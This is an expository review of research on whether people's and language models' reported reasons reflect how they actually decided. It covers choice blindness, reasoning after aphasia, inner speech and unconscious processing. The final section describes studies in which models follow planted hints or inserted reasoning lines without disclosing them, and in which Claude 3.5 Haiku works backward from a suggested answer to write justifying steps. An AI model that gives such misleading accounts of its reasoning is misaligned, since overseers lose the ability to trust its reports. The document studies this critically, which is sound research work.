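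In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces to see whether people could do better with help. For some of the choices, an interviewer guided people through a careful description of how they had chosen. According to Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people detected 80% of the swaps after such an interview and 33% without one. This agrees with Hurlburt's view that people can report much more about their experience when someone trains and questions them carefully. But the interview may not have given them access to their reasons. Going back over a choice in detail also refreshes the memory of the face, and someone who remembers the face will notice the swap whether or not she knows why she liked it.

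### Whether people notice the swaps

Experimenters could not ask people to watch for swaps without giving away the trick, so all the early studies relied on people objecting unprompted. Some may have noticed a swap and said nothing. Grassi and colleagues tested this possibility at Tübingen, using a computer instead of a conjuring trick. Forty-one people judged which of two colour photographs was more beautiful. In eight of 30 trials, the computer later showed them the photograph they had rejected. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise, for five seconds before they explained their choice.

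People mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers told them about the swaps, showed them all the pairs, and asked which ones had been affected. They picked out 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and seldom picked a pair that had not been swapped. The ten people who had mentioned no swaps did as well on this test as the others. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for them. Those who had objected only sometimes often said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made a mistake. People's pupils also widened more after a swap than in ordinary trials, whether or not they mentioned it.

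The memory test alone would not prove that people had noticed the swaps at the time. Someone who has just learned about them and sees both photographs again may remember praising the sunset and realise only then that she would have chosen the lake. But 30 of the 41 had described the wrong photographs when asked if they had noticed something special, before the researchers revealed anything, which is hard to explain as hindsight.

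A second experiment, with 23 people, used faces, the most common material in choice-blindness experiments, and its results were less decisive. Participants mentioned 60% of the swaps at the time, but could later identify only 29% of those they had not mentioned, and they wrongly picked more pairs. Their pupils widened even after swaps that they neither mentioned nor identified. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed the swaps. They dispute the conclusion of Pärnamets and colleagues, who in 2023 also found wider pupils after unmentioned swaps but attributed them to mental effort. Vogel describes the difference in that study as very small and uses it as evidence that people were not hiding anything. A wider pupil shows that something in the brain responded to the swap, but not that the person was aware of it, because a process below awareness could have the same effect.

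If people notice the swap and invent reasons anyway, they are not confabulating. Some of the explanations that the Lund team collected in 2006 may have been invented this way. People who play along with an experiment will try to sound natural, which would help explain why the two sets of explanations are similar. The similarity would then be weaker evidence about sincere reports.

Marchant and colleagues studied why people might not report a swap. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, which showed them the face they had not chosen in the 7th, 10th and 14th trials. After the eighth trial, some of the students saw a fake error message and went to get help. An actor playing the experimenter either fixed the problem confidently or admitted that he did not really know how. At the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent experimenter said they had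 chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error message. By the last swap, the differences were no longer significant.

In a second experiment, an actor in the waiting room praised or criticized the laboratory before the session. None of the students who heard praise reported the first swap, but a quarter of those who heard criticism did. An online version with 442 people, which varied only the welcome message, found a smaller effect in the same direction. In both experiments, people who expected incompetence were also slightly more likely to report swaps that had not happened.

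The researchers suggest that a swap produces a weak and unreliable sense that something is wrong, and that people speak up only if this sense is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on whom they expect to be at fault. A student who trusts the experimenter will assume that she has misremembered, while one who has just watched him struggle with the computer is more likely to blame him. If so, it may be wrong to ask only whether people noticed, because a person can have a doubt and dismiss it. But even after meeting the incompetent experimenter, fewer than half reported any given swap.

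People have no reason to keep quiet about a swap they notice if the experimenter has told them to look for swaps. Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) gave people this instruction in an online experiment, reported in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*. According to Vogel's thesis, half of the 200 participants took part in the usual way and missed 58% of the swapped faces. The other half knew that swaps would occur and had to report them, and they still missed 24%.

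This is the best evidence that choice blindness is sometimes real, but it also suggests that the usual experiments exaggerate it. The instruction may have made people less reluctant to object, but it may also have made them study the faces more carefully, so we cannot use the difference of 34 percentage points to work out how many people in the ordinary version noticed the swap and kept quiet. Someone who misses a swap while looking for it may simply have forgotten a stranger's face, which is more a failure to remember the picture than ignorance of her own mind.

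The results of another experiment in the same thesis are harder to explain by forgetting. Eighty people chose a face by dragging a cursor to it. In some trials the computer pushed the cursor to the wrong face but then showed them the face they had wanted. They rejected it 59% of the time, with high confidence, and were much less likely to choose it later. They seem to have reasoned that because the cursor had gone to the wrong face, the face they were shown could not be the one they wanted. Carruthers's theory depends on evidence like this. However, the choice was a minor one, and people who remembered it only faintly would have had good reason to trust what they saw the cursor do.

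### Whether the preference itself changes

In *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, the philosophers Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019) point out that a person could accept a swap without being wrong about what she prefers. In their example, a girl called Anna asks for chocolate ice cream. Her mother mishears, praises her for choosing vanilla and asks why she did. Anna answers that vanilla is more delicate. She may be mistaken about what she chose, or she may have changed her mind on hearing her mother and be giving a good reason for what she now wants. In the second case, she has failed to notice that her preference changed.

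Some researchers think that people in at least some of these experiments honestly describe what they like about the option they were given. In one study, shoppers chose between two jams, tasted the rejected one again believing it was their favourite, and explained what they liked about it. Most did not notice the switch, even with flavours as different as grapefruit and cinnamon-apple. A shopper may well have liked the jam on the second tasting, and her reasons could have been an honest description of its taste.

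If preferences change, people should choose the swapped-in option when they get another chance, and they often do. In Vogel's experiment, people who had missed a swap were more likely to pick the swapped-in face the next time, whether or not they knew about the swaps in general. But they would also do this if they had at first been wrong about their choice and then came to like the face because they believed they had chosen it or had just heard themselves praise it. Cushman's account of rationalisation predicts this. The two explanations differ in whether the preference changed before or after people gave their reasons, and a second choice at the end of the experiment comes too late to show which happened.

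A better experiment would make a single unannounced swap and interrupt people before they explained their choice. The experimenters would pay some of them for correctly saying which face they had first picked. People who had noticed the swap but kept quiet would now name the original face. Those who named the swapped face would have lost track of their choice, but their preference might not have changed. Other people would therefore rate the attractiveness of both faces at the same point, mixed in with new faces. If they still rated the original face higher, they would have been about to defend a choice against their own preference. If they already rated the swapped face higher, their preference would have changed before they gave any reasons, and those reasons could be true. The answer may differ from person to person, as Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett expect.

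None of these outcomes would show whether people's reasons for their ordinary choices are true. The shoppers in the stocking study knew which pair they had picked and were wrong only about why, whereas people who miss a swap are wrong about what they picked. To connect these two kinds of error, an experimenter could calculate a person's weights and then swap her choices between homes. Suppose a woman has taken the larger home in nearly every pair, and the computer then shows a smaller one as her choice. If she explains that she has always cared most about the kitchen, she is fitting her reasons to the home in front of her. But if she says the choice is odd because she has been going by size, she knows how she has been choosing.

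## How much people reason without words or without awareness

Reasoning without language is different from reasoning without awareness. A man who wonders if his sofa will fit through a door can picture himself turning it without using words, and he knows he is doing so. By contrast, the students who named Tide because they had learned "ocean–moon" were influenced by words without knowing it.

How much people reason without words matters most for the view that words do part of the thinking, because on that view people who lose language should think worse. How much people reason without awareness matters more for the other two views. If people carry out long chains of reasoning without awareness, they can report little of that reasoning, and most of the reasons they give must come from somewhere else.

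### Reasoning after the loss of language

Plato called thought a silent conversation of the soul with itself, and the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote that a severe deficit of language would bring a "severe deficit of thought", according to The New York Times (2024). Researchers can test whether thought depends on language by studying people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review several decades of such tests. Some people with severe aphasia can still solve arithmetic and logic problems, reason about causes, work out what someone else believes, and find their way around, even though they cannot put their thoughts into sentences or understand other people's sentences. Other patients also reason badly, which Fedorenko and colleagues attribute to damage in neighbouring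 parts of the brain. They conclude that nobody has yet found a form of thought that requires language. Good language doesn't guarantee good thinking either, since people with some genetic disorders have an intellectual disability but speak almost normally.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two men, S.A. and G.S., who had extensive damage to the language areas of the brain. Neither could reliably tell who splashed whom in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". In one test, they saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1, and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, about as well as people of their age without brain damage. On a standard test of completing visual patterns, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their ages.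 G.S. also drew diagrams of some of the rules, including the one for reversing a list, so he could report what he had worked out without using sentences.

Two patients are too few to estimate how people usually reason, but one clear exception is enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason without grammar.

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, found a less encouraging pattern in a larger group. One of their tests was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people use feedback to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and to notice when the rule changes. Seventy percent of the patients completed at least two of the six categories, but none of those with a severe loss of comprehension did. Many patients whose main difficulty was grammar did well. Baldo and colleagues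 agree that people can reason without grammar, but doubt that they can reason as well without the meanings of words.

Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages several systems at once, so patients may lose two abilities together even if neither depends on the other. They therefore give more weight to patients who lose one ability and keep the other. The principle is sound, but the grammatical tests they emphasise do not rule out that S.A. and G.S. still had some single words. A man who cannot understand "The diver splashed the dolphin" might still be able to say "backwards" to himself. Clark's claim that words serve as tools is largely about such labels, so the two cases are weaker evidence against it than against the idea that people think in sentences.

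Aphasia does not always eliminate inner speech either. Most participants in the pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* said they used it often. One man said that he sometimes saw the words, as if on a teleprompter, instead of hearing them. These are self-reports, and the participants may have had milder aphasia than S.A. and G.S., but the reports are a reason not to assume that someone who struggles to speak has no words in mind.

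Adults with aphasia used language for decades before developing it, and they may have learned ways of reasoning through language that they can now use without words. Deaf children whose parents do not sign are a better test, because some go years with almost no language. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, these children can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and understand chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

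Researchers disagree about whether logic comes before language. Suppose a toy is in one of two cups and the first turns out to be empty. An infant or an ape who looks in the second may have reasoned "it is in one or the other, not in the first, so in the second". It may also have just stopped considering the empty cup and searched the remaining place where a toy might be. Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, reviews such evidence and concludes that animals and children too young to talk probably do not make logical inferences. If she is right, learning a language could be what makes logic possible, even for someone who can still reason logically after losing language.

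### What the language areas do while people reason

Brain scans let researchers study reasoning in people with intact language. The usual method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of which areas are active. Researchers first find each person's language areas by comparing activity while she reads sentences with activity while she reads lists of invented words. Then they measure activity in the same areas during other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these areas are almost inactive during arithmetic, logic puzzles, reading computer code and thinking about other people's beliefs. These tasks rely on other areas, some of them nearby.

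Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults, at least 17 of whom did each reasoning task. People's language areas responded slightly more when they were working out the rule for a list of numbers than when they were applying a rule they had been given. This difference was less than a quarter of the difference between the same areas' responses to sentences and to invented words. The language areas did not respond significantly more to harder visual patterns than to easier ones.

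The researchers also compared easier and harder arguments in words. In the easier kind, people read that if a block is large, it is not yellow, and that the block is large. They then judged whether it follows that the block is not yellow. In the harder kind, they read instead that the block is yellow, and judged whether it follows that the block is not large. It does, because a large block could not have been yellow. The language areas were very active during both kinds, since both involve reading sentences, but they were no more active during the harder kind. Other areas in the frontal and parietal lobes were more active during the harder kind. In related work, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* describes a network of frontal areas that supports abstract reasoning and is separate from the language areas.

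The comparison of arguments shows that the language areas do not work harder when deduction is harder. They could still contribute to deduction, because subtracting activity for easy arguments from activity for hard ones removes anything they do equally for both. Testing S.A. and G.S. could not settle this, since the two could not read the arguments, and the visual patterns they completed require guessing a rule as well as deducing from it. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to test pure deduction without words, and that people may use language too briefly for fMRI to detect.

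Some neuroscientists object more broadly that averaging and subtracting scans leaves only the areas that respond to language every time, and removes those that take part only in some contexts. If so, the "language areas" are only part of where the brain processes language. This objection weakens the scanning evidence more than the evidence from aphasia, which depends on what patients can do.

In the rejoinder *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull (2024) argues that language, like art, has no purpose, and that it creates thoughts instead of expressing them. Chomsky and his followers often use "language" to mean an inner system for combining ideas, with speech as only its outward product. A person could in principle lose the outward product and keep the system. But then neither aphasia nor scans of people reading could count against the theory, and the theory would also tell us little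 about verbal reports, which are made of ordinary words. The claim at issue here is that the words themselves help people think.

### People who report little inner speech

If inner speech helps people think, those who seldom use it should do worse on some tasks. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) gave 1,037 people a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether they think problems through by silently talking to themselves. They then gave four tasks to 46 people with low scores and 47 with high scores.

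| Task | Result for people with less inner speech |
|---|---|
| Remembering five written words in order | Worse: 3.69 words correct against 4.19 for unrelated words |
| Judging from two pictures whether their names rhyme | Less accurate: 84% against 92% for pairs such as "sock" and "clock" |
| Alternating between adding 3 and subtracting 3 | No reliable difference, even without a cue to show which came next |
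| Telling apart two silhouettes of cats or dogs | No difference |

People take longer to distinguish two dogs than a dog and a cat, and the shared name might be the reason, so the researchers expected the groups to differ in the last task. Both groups showed the same delay. In the memory and rhyming tasks, people with little inner speech who said they had talked aloud did about as well as the others. This suggests that speech helped, whether silent or aloud, but participants chose whether to talk, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

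Both tasks on which performance was worse involve the sounds of words, so we would expect silent speech to affect rhyming. The switching task is closer to ordinary thinking, and people seem to have found substitutes for silent speech when doing it. Some told the researchers that they tapped with the index finger for one operation and the middle finger for the other (University of Copenhagen, 2024).

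Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the word anendophasia for having no inner speech at all. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, replied that their results provide no compelling evidence that such people exist. The objection is fair, because people could enter the low group with a score of 3.5 out of 5, and someone with that score may still talk to themselves sometimes. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026) argues that people with no inner speech, or almost none, probably do exist and may be common, but that establishing this requires carefully examining their experience, as Hurlburt's sampling method tries to do. Whether someone has no inner speech or very little makes little difference to the question of whether thinking needs words, provided that she can still think when she has none.

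### Keeping inner speech busy

Other experimenters have temporarily blocked people's inner speech. In 2003 Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake had people alternate between adding and subtracting while saying "a-b-c" over and over. This slowed the switching more than tapping a foot did, but it had little effect when each problem had a plus or minus sign beside it. People had apparently been telling themselves which operation came next, and didn't need to when they could see the sign.

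Emerson and Miyake took away a method that people normally use and gave them no time to find another. People who have managed without inner speech for years have had time to learn another method, such as tapping their fingers. This difference could explain why the result seems to conflict with the previous experiment, in which people with little inner speech switched well without cues.

To test categorisation, Lupyan (2009) had people pick the odd one out while remembering verbal or visual material. Remembering verbal material made it harder to group things by a single perceptual feature, but not to group things that go together in everyday life. Remembering visual material did not have this selective effect. People with aphasia often have the same selective difficulty with single-feature grouping, and Lupyan concluded that language helps people group things this way even when nobody is speaking.

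Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed 101 experiments of this kind in 2023. Blocking inner speech tended to harm mental arithmetic, tasks in which people have to remind themselves what to do, and memory and categorisation of items that are easy to name. The evidence of harm was weaker for working out what other people think and for reasoning about detailed shapes that are hard to name. Logic may belong in this second group. In 1993, Toms, Morris and Ward found that repeating words did not harm people's reasoning from "if" sentences, but having to remember other material did.

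Kean and colleagues doubt that such experiments can show much about thinking in language. Many studies don't compare the verbal task with an equally difficult nonverbal one, so the harm may come from distraction. Repeating a syllable also occupies the brain areas that control articulation, which are separate from those that process grammar and word meaning. This second point is a good objection to the claim that people think in sentences, but not to the more modest claim that they remember a number by silently pronouncing it.

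Only the modest version of the third view remains plausible. When the woman says "three hundred and forty" to herself, the words probably help her remember the number until she needs it. She may not need words to work out that she should multiply by 20 and then by 4. Kean and colleagues accept that symbols can help by storing intermediate results, but suggest that digits or diagrams might work as well as words. The woman would presumably do just as well if she wrote down 340.

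Even if the steps occurred without words, people can still report them accurately by translating them into words. G.S. translated his rule into a drawing. But the report won't show what form the thought took, and someone who hears a neat sequence of sentences could easily suppose that the person had thought in those sentences.

### Calculating with numbers one has not seen

Psychologists agree that a great deal of mental processing happens below awareness. A person speaking a sentence gets dozens of grammatical details right without being able to say how. Psychologists disagree about whether people can also carry out a new sequence of steps without awareness, as they would need to do to solve a problem unconsciously.

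Sackur and Dehaene's 2009 experiment suggests that people cannot carry out two mental steps in sequence without awareness, because participants failed to add two to an unseen digit and then compare the total with five. Even when people saw the digit clearly, they had trouble keeping the steps separate. If the digit is 4, for example, the correct answer is "more than five" because the total is six, but 4 itself is less than five. The comparison begins before the addition is finished and at first uses the 4, so the two answers compete. A person who reports "I added two, and then I compared" describes the intended order but leaves out the overlap.

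In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (2012), Asael Sklar and colleagues made the much stronger claim that people had solved problems in several steps without knowing that there was a problem. They showed a problem such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one eye while bright, changing patterns filled the view of the other. Such patterns can keep a picture out of awareness for a second or more, far longer than the brief flashes used in most earlier work. People then had to read aloud a number shown in plain view, and they were slightly quicker if it was the answer to the hidden problem. In the same experiment, the effect appeared for subtraction but not for addition.

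Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018. Once they allowed for differences between the target numbers, the evidence for any effect was generally weak, and the data did not support a real difference between subtraction and addition. They also looked for a pattern common in experiments with numbers. If people had reached the answer 2, they should have named 3 faster than 8, because 3 is closer to 2, but they did not. When Andrew Karpinski and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found an effect for addition and none for subtraction, the opposite of the original result.

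David Shanks pointed out a problem with how such experiments establish that people saw nothing. Researchers usually give a short test of awareness and exclude anyone who does better than chance. Suppose someone sees enough to get 60% right in the long run, where guessing gives 50%. On a short test, she may score 50% by bad luck and stay in the experiment. The remaining group will then include people who saw some of the sums, and a small effect could come entirely from them.

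An effect that changes from subtraction to addition between experiments is poor evidence that people do arithmetic unconsciously, though none of this proves that they can't.

### Leaving a decision to the unconscious

Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues proposed in 2006 that people make complicated choices better if they stop thinking about them. In one experiment, people read 12 facts about each of four imaginary cars, one of which had mostly good features. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams for the same time. More of the anagram solvers chose the best car than of those who had thought about the cars. Dijksterhuis and colleagues inferred that the anagram solvers had kept weighing the facts unconsciously, and had done it better than people could consciously.

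If this were right, it would be a serious problem for anyone who trusts the reasons people give for their choices. People would do the weighing that settles a choice while busy with something else, and any account they gave of it would be a guess.

Later results were mixed, so Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) combined the earlier experiments and ran a large new one with 399 people, under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable. They found no advantage for people who had been distracted. Among the earlier experiments, only those with few participants had shown the advantage, and chance results are most common in small studies. It is also unclear whether the distracted group was ever thinking unconsciously. People often form an opinion while they are still reading the facts, so the distracted group could simply have remembered theirs after the anagrams.

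If unconscious arithmetic and unconscious weighing do not exist, the view that people make up their reasons afterwards is only slightly weakened. The influences that Nisbett and Wilson studied, such as a word learned earlier or a position on a table, were simple, as is Evans's matching bias, and none of them requires a chain of steps. But defenders of the view could not assume that whenever someone reaches a good answer, they reasoned carefully without being aware of it. The absence of these unconscious processes would do more to support Ericsson and Simon's account. If people have to be conscious of one result before they can use it in the next step, they should be able to report the intermediate results of an unfamiliar problem, though well-practised problems remain an exception.

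### When describing something makes people worse at it

In some experiments, unlike those above, putting something into words made people perform worse. In a 1990 study, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery, then had some of them describe the robber's face while others did an unrelated task. Those who described the face were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up afterwards.

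The effect became well known but seemed to shrink in later studies. In 2014, more than 30 laboratories repeated the experiment to an agreed plan and found that the effect was real but depended heavily on when people described the robber. Describing him straight after the film, 20 minutes before the line-up, lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points. Describing him after a wait, just before the line-up, lowered them by 16 points.

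Describing a face may affect more than memory. The robber was always in the line-up, so anyone who answered "he isn't there" was wrong. Joseph Clare and Stephan Lewandowsky found in 2004 that describing a face makes people more reluctant to choose anyone, and that the harm disappeared when they had to choose. Struggling to describe a face may make witnesses less confident in their memory without making the memory worse.

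Looking for rules or describing them in words can also make people worse at using them. In the 1960s Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters that looked random but followed hidden rules about which letter could come after which. Afterwards, they did well above chance at telling which new strings followed the rules, but they could not state the rules. In a later experiment, Reber told some people in advance to look for rules, and they did worse than people who had only memorised the strings. Marte Fallshore and Schooler reported in 1993 that describing what they had learned made people worse at recognising the same rules in strings made from a new set of letters.

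This evidence is less secure than the evidence on faces. Other researchers often failed to find any harm from looking for rules. People also know more than they show when asked to state the rules. In 1984, Donelson Dulany and colleagues reported that when participants marked the part of each string that made it right or wrong, their marks accounted for how well they did. Participants may have learned that certain pairs of letters often occur together, and been able to point to the pairs, without having any rule in mind. If so, asking for rules meant asking for something they never used. Ericsson and Simon criticized many older studies for the same problem.

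Giving reasons can change what people prefer. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Schooler asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings. The average correlation was 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. In 1993 Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Students who listed their reasons before choosing were less happy with their poster a few weeks later than students who didn't.

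Wilson's explanation combines two of the three views. People do not know exactly why they like a jam, so they write down reasons that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky it is. They then come to prefer whichever jam these invented reasons favour, so the reasons help determine their next rating. This fits Cushman's account, except that the invented reasons seem to have made the students' judgements worse. Students need not like what experts like, though. The posters are better evidence of worse judgement because the students themselves judged the result. The jam study is small, and nobody has repeated it on the scale of the robbery experiment.

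These harms do not show that all verbal reports distort thinking. Students who explained their taste in jam and players who gave a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi were both doing what Ericsson and Simon call Level 3 verbalisation, but it helped the players. This is perhaps because a player can say everything that matters about a move, such as which disc is in the way, while most of what makes a jam pleasant or a face familiar is hard to put into words. People who have to explain a taste or describe a face are likely to talk about the parts they can describe and then give those parts too much weight.

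## Whether a model's written reasoning describes how it reached its answer

People who have to explain why they like a jam tend to give reasons that are easy to put into words. A language model's explanations could mislead in a similar way, but researchers are more likely to catch the mistake because they can inspect and alter the model's calculations.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into parts because a text can have one and lack another. First, the written steps must matter to the answer. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. If a researcher changes the 340 to 350 and the model still answers 408, it did not need that step. Second, the reasoning must lead to the answer rather than be chosen to fit it. If the question mentions that a teacher got 418, and the model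 picks steps that lead to 418, its reasoning fails this condition. Finally, the text must include everything that decided the answer, so this model would have to mention the teacher. It need not describe every internal calculation, just as a pupil need not explain how 68 came to mind.

Barez and colleagues add that the steps should be logically sound, but they accept that a model can reason badly. A faithful record of bad reasoning would include its mistakes.

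### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

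To find these processes, the researchers trained a "replacement model", which imitates parts of the original model using 30 million units called features. They did this because a single unit in the original usually contributes to many unrelated computations, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Many features, by contrast, respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. For a given question, the researchers can then draw a diagram of which features influence which others. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explains the method in detail.

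The replacement model only approximates the original, so such a diagram is a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by changing features in the original and checking how the output changes. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successes.

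Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum in one word, and then asked how it got 95. Its reply described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. When they traced the 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same two processes, neither of which carries a 1. The reply is partly right, because the model does use a memorised sum of 6 and 9, but the rest describes the method that schools teach. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people explain their behaviour with theories they share with those around them.

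However, the model gave this explanation after its answer, so it is a retrospective report of a calculation done without written steps. Barez and colleagues count it as unfaithful chain of thought, but it is weak evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it might well have used those words to reach its answer.

### Hints that go unmentioned

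To test reasoning that comes before the answer, researchers often plant a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that favours another option, and select the cases where the model switches to that option. They then check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson did with people, except that researchers can run one model on the same question with and without the hint. So, apart from some randomness in the output, they know that the hint changed that particular answer. Smith and Miller found that the experiments on people lacked this information about individual answers.

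In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that the models then often chose B, and when B was wrong they wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and none of the explanations mentioned the position. The models resemble the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right and praised their quality.

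Developers have since used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write much longer chains of thought. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these models by putting an answer in the prompt as a hint. According to Barez and colleagues, when the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These rates are low, but reasoning models mention hints more often than their predecessors. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) showed models easy questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then used the square to mark the option they were suggesting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models without reasoning training, mentioned the square 3% of the time, compared with 25% for DeepSeek's reasoning model and 35% for Google's.

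The rate also depends heavily on the hint. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models mentioned a supposedly leaked answer only 1–3% of the time, a hint that appealed to their tendency to please people 17–47% of the time, and correct hints written as equations more than 80% of the time. The paper suggests that training discourages models from admitting that they used privileged information. The high rate for equations may have a simpler explanation. A model has to work out an equation, and does so in the text, but it can copy a leaked answer without writing anything about it. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how faithful a model is in general.

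*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a variation in which researchers inserted lines into the models' own chains of thought, such as a remark that the model should avoid Lincoln. Some lines were plausible, while others, labeled "extreme", blatantly conflicted with how the models are supposed to behave. The models mostly did what the lines suggested but seldom disclosed that the lines had influenced them.

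| Model | Disclosed an extreme line | Disclosed a plausible line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | about 71% |

In this experiment, the models clearly used the text in their chain of thought, since changing it changed their answers. But their own accounts usually left out the line that changed the answer. Someone who relied on those accounts would usually have missed the cause, which they could have found by reading the whole chain of thought.

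Lindsey and colleagues traced how a hint affected a model's internal computation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out, and told it that a person had calculated the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. Internally, it had started from the suggested 4 and divided by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, it wrote reasoning that led to that answer. In a similar problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root correctly whatever answer the person had suggested.

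### Whether an omission makes the text unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete texts as unfaithful. A model does many things at once, so a short text has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought that omits the hint could still describe other reasoning that the model used. They gave three small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and the usual test classified at least 80% of the resulting chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same texts.

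One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain of thought must have contributed to the original answer. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains of thought, and in one setting it changed for 60%.

Another test separates the two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. It can do so directly, or by changing the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava measured each by mixing questions and reasoning from different runs. With invented numbers, the results for one question might look like this:

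| Question | Reasoning from | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | the run without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | the run without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | the run with the hint | 45% |

Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises the probability by 20 percentage points, the direct effect. Keeping the original question but using the reasoning written under the hint raises it by 35 points, the indirect effect. If the reasoning were only a justification made afterwards, the indirect effect would be zero. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three models and on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

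This is strong evidence that the text helps produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the text accurately describes why the model answered as it did. In the cosine problem, the written 0.8 presumably helped the model reach 4, so that chain of thought could pass this test. It would still mislead anyone who thought the model had calculated 0.8, because the text leaves out how the model got that number.

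Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times and counted how often at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the figure was close to 90% with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the models often omit the hint for lack of space. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). A reader usually sees only one attempt. They reply that luck would have raised the figure for every type of hint, whereas repetition made little difference when they used black squares or put the answer in the prompt's formatting. But we would also expect this pattern if the models almost never mention those types of hint.

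The objection does show that leaving out the hint doesn't prove the rest of the text is made up. Counts of how often models mention the hint can also be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to detect these mentions, and it found only 31% of those that people found. Their main conclusions still held when they kept only texts that contained none of the hint's words.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

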